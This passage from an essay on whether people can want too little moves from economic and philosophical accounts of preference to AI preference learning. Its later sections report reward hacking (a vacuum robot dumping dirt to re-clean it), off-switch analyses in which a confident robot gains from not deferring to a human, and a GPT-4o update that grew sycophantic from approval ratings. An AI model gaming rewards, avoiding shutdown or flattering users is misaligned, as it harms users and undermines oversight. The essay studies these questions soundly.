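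Sen's main reason was that people sometimes act from what he called commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you try to stop it, you may be helping yourself too, which Sen called sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, that is commitment, and your choice may leave you worse off. If Ana spends every Tuesday with a dull uncle because she promised her mother she would, her choice doesn't show that the visits are good for her.

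He later argued that we can't even judge whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing their motives. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but leaves it when it is the last one. She has chosen an apple over nothing and then nothing over an apple, which looks like a contradiction until we know that she didn't want to deprive anyone else.

Sen's objections separate what Ana chooses from what is good for her, so it makes sense again to ask whether she wants too little, though they don't show that she does. The distinction is easy to lose. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most of them didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

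### What she would want if she knew more

John Harsanyi judged what is good for a person by what she herself wants, but he admitted that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. So in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* he distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

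On this view, Ana can want too little. If she would prefer the cello under those conditions, she is wrong by her own standards to prefer the videos. But if she would still prefer the videos, Harsanyi would say they are better for her, even if someone with an objective list disagreed.

Harsanyi also had a way to measure how *strongly* people want things, using the risks they accept. His Mr X pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Harsanyi infers that winning matters at least a thousand times as much to Mr X as losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. We can use the same method on Ana. Let p be the lowest chance of success at which she would give up her videos to try the cello, with failure counting as 0. Then

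D(cello)/D(videos) = 1/p.

If she insists on a two-in-three chance, she wants the cello 1.5 times as much as the videos. Let q be the lowest chance she would accept with full information and a clear head. If q is one in five, the cello is worth five times as much to her as the videos. On Harsanyi's view, then, the undervaluation claim is that p is usually greater than q for better goods. In the earlier example, Ana had a one-in-three chance of learning to play well. That is less than she insists on now but more than she would need if she were better informed, so she turns down a gamble she should take.

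Critics such as John Rawls objected that these choices show only how people feel about gambling. Harsanyi replied that people's attitudes to risk need explaining, and that the explanation is how much they care about the prizes. That seems right about Mr X and his car. But Ana might refuse a fair gamble because she can't bear the uncertainty, and we would then mistake that for a weak desire to play.

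A more basic difficulty is deciding whether Ana's state of mind on Sunday or on Tuesday is "most conducive to rational choice". Knowing the facts may not be enough either. She could read every study of amateur cellists and still feel nothing at the thought of being one, because she could know that people love playing without knowing what they love about it. Harsanyi conceded that we often lack reliable information about people's true preferences.

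### The ideal adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed person would want her uninformed self to want, instead of what she would want for herself. In "Moral Realism" he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body, and could vividly imagine each drink's effects on him, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

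Railton needs the extra step because full information changes what a person has reason to do. A version of Ana who already knew everything about the cello would have no use for a beginner's lesson, but she could still want the actual Ana to take one. On Railton's view, this informed adviser's wishes for Ana determine what is good for her, so Ana wants the cello too little if the adviser would want her to want it more.

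He also thought that people's wants tend to move towards their interests through trial and error. If the shop has no milk and Lonnie happens to buy a clear drink, he will feel better and may ask for it next time. This suggests we should expect people to go on wanting too little when it comes to things they try once or never, because they can't correct themselves as they can about drinks, which they choose every day. The idea fits the experiment in which people became less pessimistic about talking to strangers after doing it every day for a week.

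Lonnie's adviser needs to know only about a few drinks, but an adviser judging what would be best for Ana's whole life needs to know what it would be like to live each of the lives open to her. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), asked how anyone could learn this.

If the adviser lives the lives one after another, each life changes her, so she comes to the second with tastes and memories from the first. If she rates the cello 10 when she tries it last and 6 when she tries it first, we have no more reason to trust one rating than the other. She also can't experience some lives at all while remembering others. Part of the young monk's experience is having no idea what a cook's life is like, and an adviser who remembers being a cook can't experience that ignorance.

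So perhaps she forgets each life before she starts the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. She would then remember loving the monastery, loving the kitchen, and being bored by each while living a different life. To compare the lives, she needs an outlook of her own. If she takes it from one of them, she favours that life, and if she forms a new one, we need a reason to trust it.

Sobel also worried that the adviser might have known lives so much better than Ana's that she would think Ana better off dead, much as some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. Such an adviser would be a bad judge of Ana's evenings. After experiencing Bostrom's utopia, she might find the cello and the videos about equally dreary and tell Ana that the choice hardly matters.

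Connie Rosati (1995) asked why Ana should listen to someone who had absorbed the experience of thousands of lives. Such a person would have a different personality from Ana's, and perhaps different concerns. Railton can stipulate that this person wishes Ana well, but Ana may not recognise those wishes as her own. The theory was attractive because it seemed to base Ana's good on her own point of view. Rosati thought that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it, at least under conditions that she would accept as the right ones for deciding.

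A more modest theory avoids some of this. Ana doesn't need someone who has lived every life, only someone enough like her who knows what it is to play and what it is to spend evenings on videos. That is close to Mill's panel of experienced judges, and training could bias her as it could bias them. I think the modest version is still useful for one decision at a time. It can't tell Ana which of all possible lives is best, and it can't support theories that need a fully idealised version of everyone. (One of these is *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at.)

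### Keeping what the choices agree on

Some economists would rather not speculate about what an idealised person would want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by choices alone. They think a person's choices should guide policy just because the person made them, whether or not they reflect a deeper aim. The problem with this approach is that people choose differently in different conditions, such as earlier or later in the week, or when the same options are in a different order.

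Their solution is to keep only the rankings that hold across all the choice situations they accept as valid. Each situation consists of a set of options and the conditions in which the person chooses among them. Option x counts as better than option y if the person never chooses y in any valid situation that offers both.

Ana's two choices show what happens when people disagree with themselves. As before, suppose that practising on Tuesday takes effort c that night and brings a benefit of 10 later, and that on the night she multiplies later benefits by b, which is below 1. On Sunday she chooses practice if c is less than 10, but on Tuesday only if c is less than 10b. If we accept both situations as valid, we get the following.

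- If c is less than 10b, she chooses practice both times, so practice is better.
- If c is greater than 10, she chooses videos both times, so videos are better.
- If c is between 10b and 10, her choices conflict, so neither is better.

The method gives no answer when b is 0.5 and c is 6, as in the first example of present bias. It fails in exactly the range where present bias makes Ana abandon her plan, so it gives an answer only on evenings when she would keep to her plan anyway.

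Bernheim and Rangel prove that no cleverer formula could fix this without overruling a choice from a valid situation. Among the criteria that never overrule such a choice, theirs ranks the most pairs of options. It also never ranks options in a circle, with a better than b, b better than c and c better than a. Saying more about Ana's Tuesday would mean overruling something she chose. Otherwise, no option counts as an improvement on her videos, because she once picked them when practice was available.

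They do allow economists to throw out choices made in situations where a person couldn't think properly. If we threw out Tuesday's choice because Ana was too tired to carry out her plan, only Sunday's would remain, and practice would be better. But somebody else could throw out Sunday's instead. Bernheim and Rangel describe one side as saying that people plan best at a distance, away from temptation, and the other as saying that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. They add that choices alone can't settle this.

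*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about every repair of this kind. It argues that deciding what counts as full information, or which conditions to ignore, requires ideas about what is good for people that don't come from their preferences. I think this is right, and it means that nobody can show from Ana's choices alone that she wants too little. But we don't have to give up on the repairs, since most people would disregard a choice that someone made while drunk, and they don't need a complete theory of the good life to do it.

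Conflicting choices are at least a sign that something may be wrong, but Marta's choices never conflict. She decided at eleven that the cello was gloomy, and she always turns down free lessons. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore have to conclude that she is better off without lessons, even if she would have loved them.

### The rational person inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people have true preferences to find. In the usual approach, which they call "preference purification", an economist treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this pictures each of us as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes our mistakes, and takes what the inner agent wants to be our true preferences.

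One of their examples is a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Already having a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so something seems to have gone wrong. But it doesn't follow that either figure is the true one.

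They then imagine Joe, who tends to take whichever food is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They ask whether he would still be more likely to take the cream cake if it was at the front. He knows precisely how the cake would taste and what fruit would do for his health. But he cannot calculate how much taste is worth in health, and he has the same feelings as Joe. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no error by taking what is in front of him. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for the cafeteria manager to respect.

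Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has made one, because everyone can agree which price is lower. The question is whether Ana's choice between the cello and the videos is more like choosing an electricity tariff or choosing a cake. If she would still pick whichever was nearest to hand when reasoning perfectly, then on a preference theory it isn't true that the cello is worth 10 to her and the videos 2. Her desires would have no fixed ratio to fall short of, so the claim that she wants too little would be neither true nor false.

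But someone can say that Ana is mistaken without believing in a second Ana inside her. If she regrets her Tuesdays whenever she thinks about them, on good days and bad, then she herself judges some of her choices to be better than others. Joe, by contrast, probably never thinks about his cake again. The objection therefore seems strongest against economists who claim to recover exact preferences from inconsistent choices, and weaker when a person's own judgment consistently favors one choice.

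Robert Sugden, one of the three, thinks economists should ask what people are free to get rather than what is best for them. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018) and earlier papers, he argues that it is good for people to have more opportunities, whether or not their preferences are consistent, because each person can then have whatever she turns out to want. On this view, a town helps Ana by hiring out cellos cheaply, letting teachers use the school hall at night, and leaving her to decide whether to come.

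This has the great merit of also helping Marta and the monk, without anyone having to decide that they are deluded. But a new option can crowd out an old one. Short-video apps widened Ana's opportunities, so she gained on Sugden's measure, even if she would have been playing by now without them. People also sometimes want fewer options, like those in the phone experiment who used a tool to limit their own apps. Sugden doubts this wish is as common as behavioural economists suppose. He could count the tool as an opportunity, but it is valuable only because it removes other opportunities.

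### Three people who may want too little

The definitions differ most clearly when we apply them to people who go wrong in different ways. In the table, Ana plans to play and doesn't, Marta has lost her wish to play, and the monk has never seriously considered another life. Each cell shows whether the person could be wanting too little under a given definition.

| Whose view | Ana | Marta | The monk |
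|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson | No, she only contradicts herself | No | No |
| Harsanyi | Yes, if she would choose the cello when informed and calm | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if he would then choose to leave |
| Railton | Yes, if her adviser would want her to want it more | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if his adviser would want him to want to leave |
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting every choice | No answer | No | No |
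| Bernheim and Rangel, without Tuesday's choice | Yes | No | No |
| Sugden | Not a question for economists | The same | The same |

Only Harsanyi's and Railton's accounts allow that all three people might want too little, and both rely on a choice or a wish that nobody can observe. Methods that use only real choices don't identify Marta or the monk as wanting too little. If those two are wrong about what they want, they have lost more than Ana because, unlike her, they have no plan to return to.

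### Goods one can't yet appreciate

Harsanyi and Railton assume that a person can learn from information what a good is worth to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul denies this for some of the most important goods. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but that you can't understand what it is like until you try. You can't change back. Paul thinks that having a child is similar in that it teaches parents something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about.

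In the earlier gamble, Ana could estimate her one-in-three chance of learning to play. But if playing is a transformative experience, she can't say what success would be worth, because she doesn't know what playing would be like for the person she would have become. So she can't know beforehand whether she wants the cello too little. Paul doesn't deny that playing has some worth. Ana might therefore still want it too little, but she wouldn't be irrational.

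Critics reply that someone considering the cello can ask cellists how much playing is worth to them. Paul answers that a person who decides this way treats her own life as an insurance company would and leaves out her own view of what matters. Paul suggests that if we choose such experiences, we do so to find out who we will become.

That seems a lot to give up for independence. If Ana is serious about how her life goes, it is sensible for her to listen to people who can see what she can't. The harder problem is that transformation can make a person glad of almost anything. All the vampires recommend being a vampire, but they now have a vampire's tastes. If the cellists' answers come from tastes they acquired through years of practice, Ana can infer that she would probably be glad to have learned, but not that being glad would be better than being content as she is.

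The cello is also less transformative than Paul's examples. Ana has heard it many times, she can hire one for a month, and she can stop whenever she likes. At each stage she learns something about what the next will be like. But the early stages are the worst guide to the later ones, so for a year or more she will be working for something that she can't yet appreciate. Unlike Paul's decision maker, who chooses once, Ana has to choose again every evening, and she needs a reason each time.

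Agnes Callard thinks that an aspirant, someone trying to acquire a value, acts on *proleptic* reasons, from a Greek word for anticipation. Such a reason has two sides. One appeals to the person as she is now, and only the person she will become can fully understand the other (Callard 2018, *The Problem of Self-Creation*). One example in Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* is learning to appreciate classical music. A student might keep herself awake through a symphony by promising herself chocolate, while also listening for something in the music that she can't hear yet.

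Suppose Ana practises the cello because she likes her teacher and has cake afterwards. If she would happily have her teacher's company and the cake without the cello, she isn't aspiring to anything. She is aspiring if she feels that these are stand-ins for a better reason, and would be disappointed to find in five years that they were still her only reasons. Lewis's schoolboy, who learns Greek for good marks, could be in either position. But a master chose Greek for him, whereas an aspirant drives her own progress with help from others.

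Callard distinguishes aspiration from what she calls self-cultivation. Someone who already values her health may join a gym in order to start liking exercise. She knows what she is after, and only her inclinations have to change. If Ana wants to play because she already loves music and knows that playing would give her more of it, she is cultivating herself, and Harsanyi could describe her well enough. Aspiration is harder to explain. Callard shows why with a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If Ana's new value follows from the values she has, she hasn't really changed. If it doesn't, it came to her from outside and isn't her own doing.

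Callard's solution is that the future cellist sets the standard for the present Ana, though we tend to think the reverse. Ana looks up to the cellist, tries to understand her and judges her own efforts by how close they come to that standard. Ana's present thoughts and desires still explain what she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Only the success of those thoughts and desires depends on the cellist she is trying to become.

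On this account, a person can want too little and know it. Callard writes that an aspirant always wants to be further along than she is, and part of what the aspirant wants is to care more. Neither Samuelson's account nor Paul's allows for someone who truthfully says, as students often do, "I don't enjoy this as much as it deserves."

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, complains that her learners have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no real desire for it. The complaint identifies a real gap. Callard herself says in *Liberal education and the possibility of valuational progress* that most of us believe opera is valuable, but that valuing it also involves acting and feeling in certain ways. Ana could believe that the cello is valuable, as millions of people do, and have no reason to give up her Tuesdays for it. But for ten years she has also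 felt a pang whenever she hears one. That pang is an ordinary desire, though perhaps only for the sound. The reviewer could say that it explains her lessons without any new kind of reason. Callard could answer that it better explains why Ana starts than why she keeps going in the third month, when the sound she hears is her own beginner's playing.

A greater difficulty is that Ana has more than one possible future. If she practises, she may become a cellist who looks back on the videos with pity. If she spends the same years on poker, she may become a card player who looks back on the cello in the same way. Each future self would approve of the path that led to her, so Ana can't use their approval to decide which one to look up to. And if she gives up, as two in three do in the example, no cellist ever exists to set the standard. Callard explains how Ana could reasonably work towards a good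 she only partly grasps, but not how she could be sure beforehand that it is a good.

Ana can still find out as she goes whether the cello is worth what she hopes. If it is, over the months she should need the cake less, hear faults she used to miss, and care about them for the music's sake. If she still plays only for the cake after two years, she should probably sell the cello and stay friends with the teacher.

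## Why behaviour alone cannot show what people want

Ana can find out what the cello is worth to her by playing it for a couple of years. An AI assistant has to infer this, usually from what she does. Suppose a year's record of her evenings shows that she watched videos on nine out of ten. The assistant could find her better videos or help her to practise. Even a longer record could be consistent with her wanting either one.

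Developers try to learn people's goals from their behaviour because goals are hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Having a machine copy people avoids this problem, but an assistant that copied Ana would reproduce her habit of watching videos in the evening. To do better than she does, it needs to know what she is trying to achieve.

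### Working backwards from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a *reward*, a number for how good each outcome is, and the system learns to behave in ways that increase it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it.

The early methods assumed that people behave optimally. Since nobody does, many later ones use a noisy-choice rule, in which the probability of an action a is

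P(a) proportional to exp(k·R(a)).

Here R(a) is the reward the person gets from action a, and k is how reliably she picks the better option. If k is 0, she chooses at random, and as k grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

When Ana chooses videos nine times as often as practice, the rule gives exp(k·(R(videos) − R(practice))) = 9, so k times the difference in reward is about 2.2. Videos are better for her by 2.2 if k is 1, or by 1.1 if k is 2. We can't work out k and the difference separately from her choices alone, but for some purposes this doesn't matter. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot that picks the best-fitting reward will act the same way even if it has the wrong k.

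But for any positive k, the rule gives videos a higher reward than practice. It allows Ana to make mistakes only if they are scattered and the worse ones are rarer. It rules out her making the same mistake most evenings, because whatever she chooses most often must have the highest reward. If people's errors are biased towards lesser goods, a system that uses this rule will treat that bias as part of what they want, and a second year of Ana choosing videos would only strengthen that conclusion.

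### Learning from comparisons

Chatbots mostly learn from ratings rather than from watching people live their lives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes an early version of the method with three repeating steps. The system acts and learns from its current estimate of the reward, people compare pairs of short clips of what it did, and the developers adjust the estimate to fit the comparisons. With a chatbot, people compare answers instead of clips. The estimate is the reward model, and the usual formula for fitting it is

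P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer.

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she is tired and asks whether to practise tonight. The chatbot could reply that she has earned a rest (answer A) or suggest ten minutes of scales (answer B). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. Training infers the scores from people's preferences, so if 73 percent of raters prefer A, the model learns to score it about 1 point higher than B.

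This is the noisy-choice rule with two options and k set to 1, so it has the same weakness. A gets the extra point whether the raters prefer it because rest is better for a tired person or because it is nicer to read.

Smart and colleagues trace these methods to the economic theory of revealed preference, and complain that AI researchers have largely adopted its assumptions without considering alternatives. Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model, but they still learn from people's comparisons. Smart and colleagues also found many papers that used AI models in place of human raters. Even a model that predicted human ratings perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes.

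### Three Anas on a Tuesday

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a system can't learn a model of human error from behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. An observer sees only the actions, and many pairs of reward and planner produce the same actions.

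Here are three explanations of why Ana watches videos on a Tuesday. As before, the effort of practice counts as −6 that night and its benefit comes later, while an evening of videos counts as 0.

| Ana | Later benefit | How she chooses | Practice on Tuesday | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of videos | 4 | Takes the better option | −6 + 4 = −2 | Videos |
| Present-biased lover of the cello | 10 | Halves later benefits, then takes the better option | −6 + 5 = −1 | Videos |
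| Perfect anti-planner who loves the cello | 10 | Takes the worse option | −6 + 10 = 4 | Videos |

A helpful assistant should leave the first Ana alone, but the other two would each gain 4 from an evening of practice. All three do the same thing every Tuesday, so the assistant cannot tell them apart by watching more Tuesdays.

A different kind of evidence can rule out some of these explanations. If Ana books a lesson on Sunday and skips it on Tuesday, she is not the first or third Ana, since neither would have booked. But other explanations still fit both days, such as that she enjoys both booking lessons and skipping them. An observer can always suppose that a person wants to do exactly what she does at each moment.

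A mirror image of the present-biased Ana has both her wants and her planner reversed. Practice brings her a pleasure of 6 tonight and a harm of 10 later. She still halves whatever comes later, but then takes the option that looks worse. On Sunday, practice looks like 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, which is worse than 0, so she books. On Tuesday, it looks like 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, which is better than 0, so she watches videos. She behaves exactly like the Ana who loves the cello, but helping her to practise would harm her.

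Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner will always produce that behaviour when given that reward, even if only by ignoring the reward. They assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observations of behaviour would not solve the problem. These pairs of planner and reward all predict the person's behaviour equally well, so the system can't choose between them by checking its predictions.

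A system that relies on behaviour alone could serve a person badly. Whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

Economists would call this a problem of *identification*. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes it as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Economists address it by adding assumptions or by finding a source of variation that separates the models. Rawat contrasts this with the usual practice in reinforcement learning, where researchers own the simulator and can generate as much data as they like. More data helps when the problem is noise, but not when two models always predict the same data.

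### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That preference would seem to rule out the absurd-sounding theory that Ana secretly hates the cello and perfectly sabotages herself.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The explanation that she wants exactly what she does is barely longer than that description, so it is among the simplest available.

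The explanation most people would find sensible has to include much more detail, such as how strong a person's present bias is, how it varies with tiredness, and how their other biases work. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would need thousands of such details.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part but call it a conjecture. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because a program's simplicity depends on the language. But the mirror image doesn't depend on the conjecture. A programmer needs only two minus signs to turn the Ana who loves the cello into the one who hates it, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't help either.

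### What has to come from outside

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions *normative* because the assumptions include views about what counts as a mistake.

If we make the fairly modest assumption that Ana has steady wants and that present bias is her only bias, we can conclude from her Sunday booking that practice is worth the effort to her, even though she skips it on Tuesday. We could also estimate how strong the bias is by watching what she does on evenings when practice is easier or harder. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, had a program infer people's preferences and biases together in roughly this way.

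This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, though, which rules out the possibility that Ana just likes booking lessons and treats her view on Sunday as the right one. A system relying on it would also miss Marta, who refuses lessons every day of the week. To discover that she might love the cello, the system would need another assumption, such as that people tend to misjudge things they have never tried.

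We could also ask people what they want, but to use their answers we have to assume when they are right about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. A developer who chooses one set of assumptions therefore takes a side in some disagreements.

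Looking at how a person's brain reaches a decision might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls in a poker game instead of folding. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she was estimating her odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know what each part of the procedure stood for, and nobody can yet read a brain that well.

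Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions will be enough for a system to learn the rest from data. Perfect anti-planners aren't much of a worry. It is harder to tell a rational person who loves videos from a present-biased person who loves the cello, because there are probably plenty of both.

### When watching more is worse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out what happens when a platform ignores this difference. It assumes that the platform wants its users to be better off but can see only how much they watch. The platform is like a well-meaning party host who sees a guest finish the crisps and refills the bowl.

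In their model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and the reflective one's wants count as what is good for her. After each video there is a probability q that her reflective system is still interested. There is also a probability p that the video hooks her impulsive system, in which case she watches the next one automatically. The researchers call p "moreishness". While she is interested, each video is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. Once her interest ends she gains nothing more, but she can't leave until a video fails to hook her. On average, the number of videos she watches is

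1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the visit is worth

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas the first term covers the videos she wanted to watch and the second covers the rest.

Let v be 3 and W be 1. The table shows what happens to Ana as the platform changes its videos.

| The platform's videos | p | q | Videos watched | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
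| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 28 |

In the last two rows the platform records the same 14 videos, but one visit is worth 28 times as much to Ana as the other. If the platform keeps making its videos more moreish, she will watch up to 15, at which point the visit is worth nothing to her. If they become any more moreish, she will delete the app, and the people running the platform would struggle to explain why one of their keenest users had suddenly left.

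More watching doesn't always mean people are worse off. If p stays low and all the videos are about equally valuable, a platform that maximises watching will come close to doing what is best for its users. Moreish videos can also be more enjoyable, so a little moreishness may come with an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the videos people watch most can fail to be the ones that serve them best for only two reasons. Either the most-watched videos are more moreish, or they hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per video, like a series of ten tutorials where one would have done.

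The researchers suggest several ways for a platform to find out which kind of videos it has:

- It can ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the third row of the table, Ana wanted to watch 5 videos and watched 14, which points to a high p.
- It can survey people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but moreish.
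- It can count visitors as well as viewing time. If each visit gets longer while fewer people come, the longer visits may be driving people away.
- It can insert a break. Someone who is still interested will carry on afterwards, while someone who was only hooked will tend to leave.
- It can turn on autoplay and compare types of video. If viewing of celebrity gossip jumps while viewing of science videos hardly changes, the gossip is probably more moreish.

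Experimenting with breaks and autoplay is better than passive observation because it changes the conditions in which people choose. But a designer still has to assume that a break returns control to the reflective system and doesn't just annoy people. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can't draw these conclusions from the data alone.

In this model no visit leaves Ana worse off on average, because her reflective system predicts how long she will be stuck and keeps her away if the visit isn't worth it. This is roughly right if people know their own habits, as most participants in the phone experiment seemed to. The model also assumes that Ana knows W, the value of doing something else. Suppose she thinks her time is worth 1 per video, but she could spend it learning the cello, which would be worth 3.5. Then even the original videos, which aren't moreish, leave her worse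 off by 5 × (3.5 − 3) = 2.5 a visit. She would leave after the five videos she meant to watch and say in the survey that she was satisfied. The platform's tests only detect failures of self-control, so they can't show that she wants the cello too little.

### A system that isn't sure of the goal

A system that can't be certain what Ana wants could at least remain uncertain and keep learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose this in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot both get the same payoff. The payoff is whatever is good for the person, but only the person knows what that is. If Ana wants coffee in the morning, the robot's goal should be for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

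When a robot is learning what a person wants, she has a reason to teach it, even if this means getting less from her own actions. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. To get the most from her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes her choice directly reflects her preferences will conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but a robot that recognises she is teaching will make 50 of each, worth 50. So even a perfectly rational person may act in a way that misrepresents her wants to a robot that doesn't know she is teaching.

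Ana could teach her assistant in the same way, by practising on an evening when she would rather not. But the game assumes that she knows what the cello is worth to her. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that the person act rationally, but still assumes that she knows the goal. If Ana underrates the cello, she will teach the assistant to underrate it too.

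Uncertainty does give a system a reason to listen. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies a robot that can either act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose Ana's assistant is considering whether to block her video app on Tuesday. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this would help her by 2 and a 40 percent chance that it would hurt her by 2. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If it asks first and she always answers correctly, the benefit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because she stops it whenever it would hurt her. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the benefit of asking is

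1.2 − 2e,

so asking is better as long as she is wrong less than 40 percent of the time.

If the assistant is certain that blocking the app would help, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 2 × (1 − e), so any chance of a wrong answer makes asking the worse choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot which is certain of the goal has a reason to ask only if the person is rational. A robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the problem to a robot that estimates what a person wants from the signals she gives. If she is less than fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, though that uncertainty may not be enough.

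These calculations treat Ana's mistakes as noise. If she is present-biased, she might refuse the block every Tuesday, whether or not it would help her. Her refusals would then tell the assistant nothing, and it should go on thinking there is a 60 percent chance that the block would help. But if it believes that she answers wrongly only 10 percent of the time, then by Bayes' theorem one refusal lowers that chance to

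(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14,

and a second lowers it to about 2 percent. The assistant began with a sensible amount of doubt and lost it within two weeks, because it had the wrong model of her errors.

An assistant could also make the opposite mistake. If it were sure that Ana had a present bias, it would ignore her refusals, even on a night when she was ill and right to refuse. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's wants as well as possible may take control away from her.

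Milli and colleagues compared a robot that obeys every order with one that works out what the person wants and does it. If the second robot has the right model of the person, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better whenever she is not perfectly rational. But in their simulations, a robot that left out some of the things the person cared about could do worse than one that obeyed. Ana's assistant, for instance, might consider her music and her sleep, but not that she watches the videos to have something to talk about with her friends. Giving the robot extra things to consider, even irrelevant ones, did much less harm and made it more obedient.

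They also suggest a way for a robot to notice that it has left something out. It obeys for a while and checks whether any set of wants it can represent would explain each order. If it often finds none, it should keep obeying. This is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't alert the assistant to Ana's present bias, because a love of videos would also explain why she asks for them every evening.

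## What happens when AI is trained on approval

Developers first train a chatbot on a large body of text and then adjust it, partly using people's ratings of its replies. If enough people in Ana's position give a thumbs-up to the reply that says they have earned a rest, training on those ratings makes such replies more common. That would do no harm if people approved of whatever served them best. Several recent studies have tested whether they do, mostly by looking at flattery.

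### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company withdrew within days. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with people and flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

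During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because it made several changes at once and called this an early assessment, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the new signal caused.

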